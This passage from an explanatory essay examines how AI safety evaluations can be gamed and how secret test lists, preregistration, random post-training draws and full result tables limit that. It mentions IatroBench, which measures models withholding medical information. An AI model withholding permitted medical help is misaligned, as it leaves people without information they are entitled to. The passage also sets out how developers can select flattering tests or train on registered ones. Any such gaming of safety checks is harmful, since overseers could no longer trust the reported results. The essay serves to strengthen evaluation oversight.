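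If the evaluator instead scores the model on one task drawn at random from a secret list, the developer does best by making the model perform well on every task it thinks might be on the list. These may include tasks the evaluator has never considered, so the evaluator benefits when the developer overestimates how much the evaluator knows. But if the developer is confident that nobody will test requests for help with fraud in Hausa, secrecy gives it no reason to make the model safer there.

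A score from one task is also very noisy. If scores vary by 20 points between tasks, averaging 16 tasks cuts the standard error from 20 points to about 5. But an evaluator that drew 16 tasks every month and published them would make 192 draws a year, and the developer would gradually learn the list. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators keep adding tasks in areas they have missed, using sources such as users' complaints.

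The researchers simulated this with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The tasks drew on eight skills, and the evaluator at first knew only about tasks that used four of them. The gap between the developer's choices and what was best for society kept growing if no new tasks were added, but rose and then shrank if they were. The worst policy was to reveal many tasks and update the list slowly, which the researchers think many benchmarks do by default. Because the simulation involved no real developers, it shows how the incentives could work but doesn't establish how large the effect would be.

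Keeping tests secret reduces public trust, because readers can't check whether the tests are fair. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, give the example of Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and also sells training data to AI developers. If the training data resembles the tests, its clients' models could have an advantage that outsiders would struggle to detect.

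They recommend keeping the questions secret while publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, the American college admissions exam, works roughly this way, and AILuminate comes close. But an AI test is harder to keep secret than an exam, because an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's servers has to send the developer every question. Publishing the design also doesn't show that the evaluator chose the hidden questions fairly. Someone independent of both the evaluator and the developer would have to inspect them.

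### Choosing the tests before the model exists

Another way to limit selection is to preregister the tests, which means publishing a dated plan before running them. For example, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed its exact prompts, pass criteria and grading scripts before collecting any data, and any later edit would have appeared in the files' public history.

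Researchers can still depart from a plan, but having one makes the changes visible. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of cases where models withhold medical information, includes a table of its departures from the plan. For instance, the researchers added a general instruction to the prompts and did not run one of the checks they had promised.

Preregistration can also help make disappointing results public. Williams and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that their simulations would beat a very simple forecast, which assumed that each problem would be as common in the new model as in the previous one. The simulations did better in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average, and OpenAI published that result.

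The same finding reveals a weakness in preregistered suites. If an older model's failure rates predict the new model's so well, a developer can register a flattering suite before the new model exists. Suppose the old model passed 24 of 40 tests, and the new one will pass 90% of those and 25% of the rest, or about 64% of the whole pool. If the developer registers a suite of eight tests that the old model passed, the new model will score about 90%.

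*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses a similar problem among researchers who use language models to analyze data. A researcher can keep rewording a prompt until a model gives the desired answer, then register that prompt as if it were new. The paper proposes that researchers register their method and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

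They tested this on questions with known answers, such as how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, where the true figure was presumably zero. When a combination of prompt and settings produced a false result on one model, it did not produce one on the next model about 73% of the time. In a preregistered trial, six of seven such combinations did not carry over to the next model.

This protection would probably be weaker for a developer's own safety tests. The researchers in that study had no control over the next model, whereas a developer can train its next model on the registered tests. Successive models from one company may also be more alike, although the protocol still blocked at least half the tricks when Thomas and colleagues looked at one company's models at a time.

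A better approach would be to register the pool of possible tests and the selection rules, then draw the tests at random once the developer has finished the model. The developer would know what kinds of test to expect but not which ones would count. It could make the draw verifiable by committing in advance to use the numbers from a future public lottery. Someone other than the developer would still have to approve the pool, for the same reason that a party shouldn't decide who is on the electoral roll.

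### Proportional representation for test results

Unlike these methods, which change who chooses, proportional representation changes how votes become seats. If the state of 50 voters elected all five of its representatives together, with seats in proportion to votes, Blue's 30 voters would win three seats and Red's 20 would win two. There would be no district lines inside the state that anyone could redraw to change that result.

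The closest equivalent in a safety report is to publish the full results instead of a count of the categories that pass. In the example of 100 prompts, a full table for the grouping by style would show eight categories at 100% and two at 0%, so readers could see that the model has more than a few minor faults.

Also publishing the worst category's score would draw attention to severe weaknesses, but that score still depends on how the categories are drawn. In the example, the worst category scores 80% when the prompts are grouped by subject and zero when they are grouped by style. A developer judged on its worst category would have a reason to spread failures thinly across categories instead of packing them into one. Publishing the grade for every prompt, labeled by subject, style and language, would let readers define their own categories. If the prompts must stay secret, the evaluator can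 still publish the labels and grades.

Even proportional representation can't give seats to people who aren't allowed to vote, and a complete table of results contains nothing about tests the evaluator left out. Better counting can make arguments about category boundaries unnecessary, but evaluations still need an inspector to draw tests that the developer did not choose.
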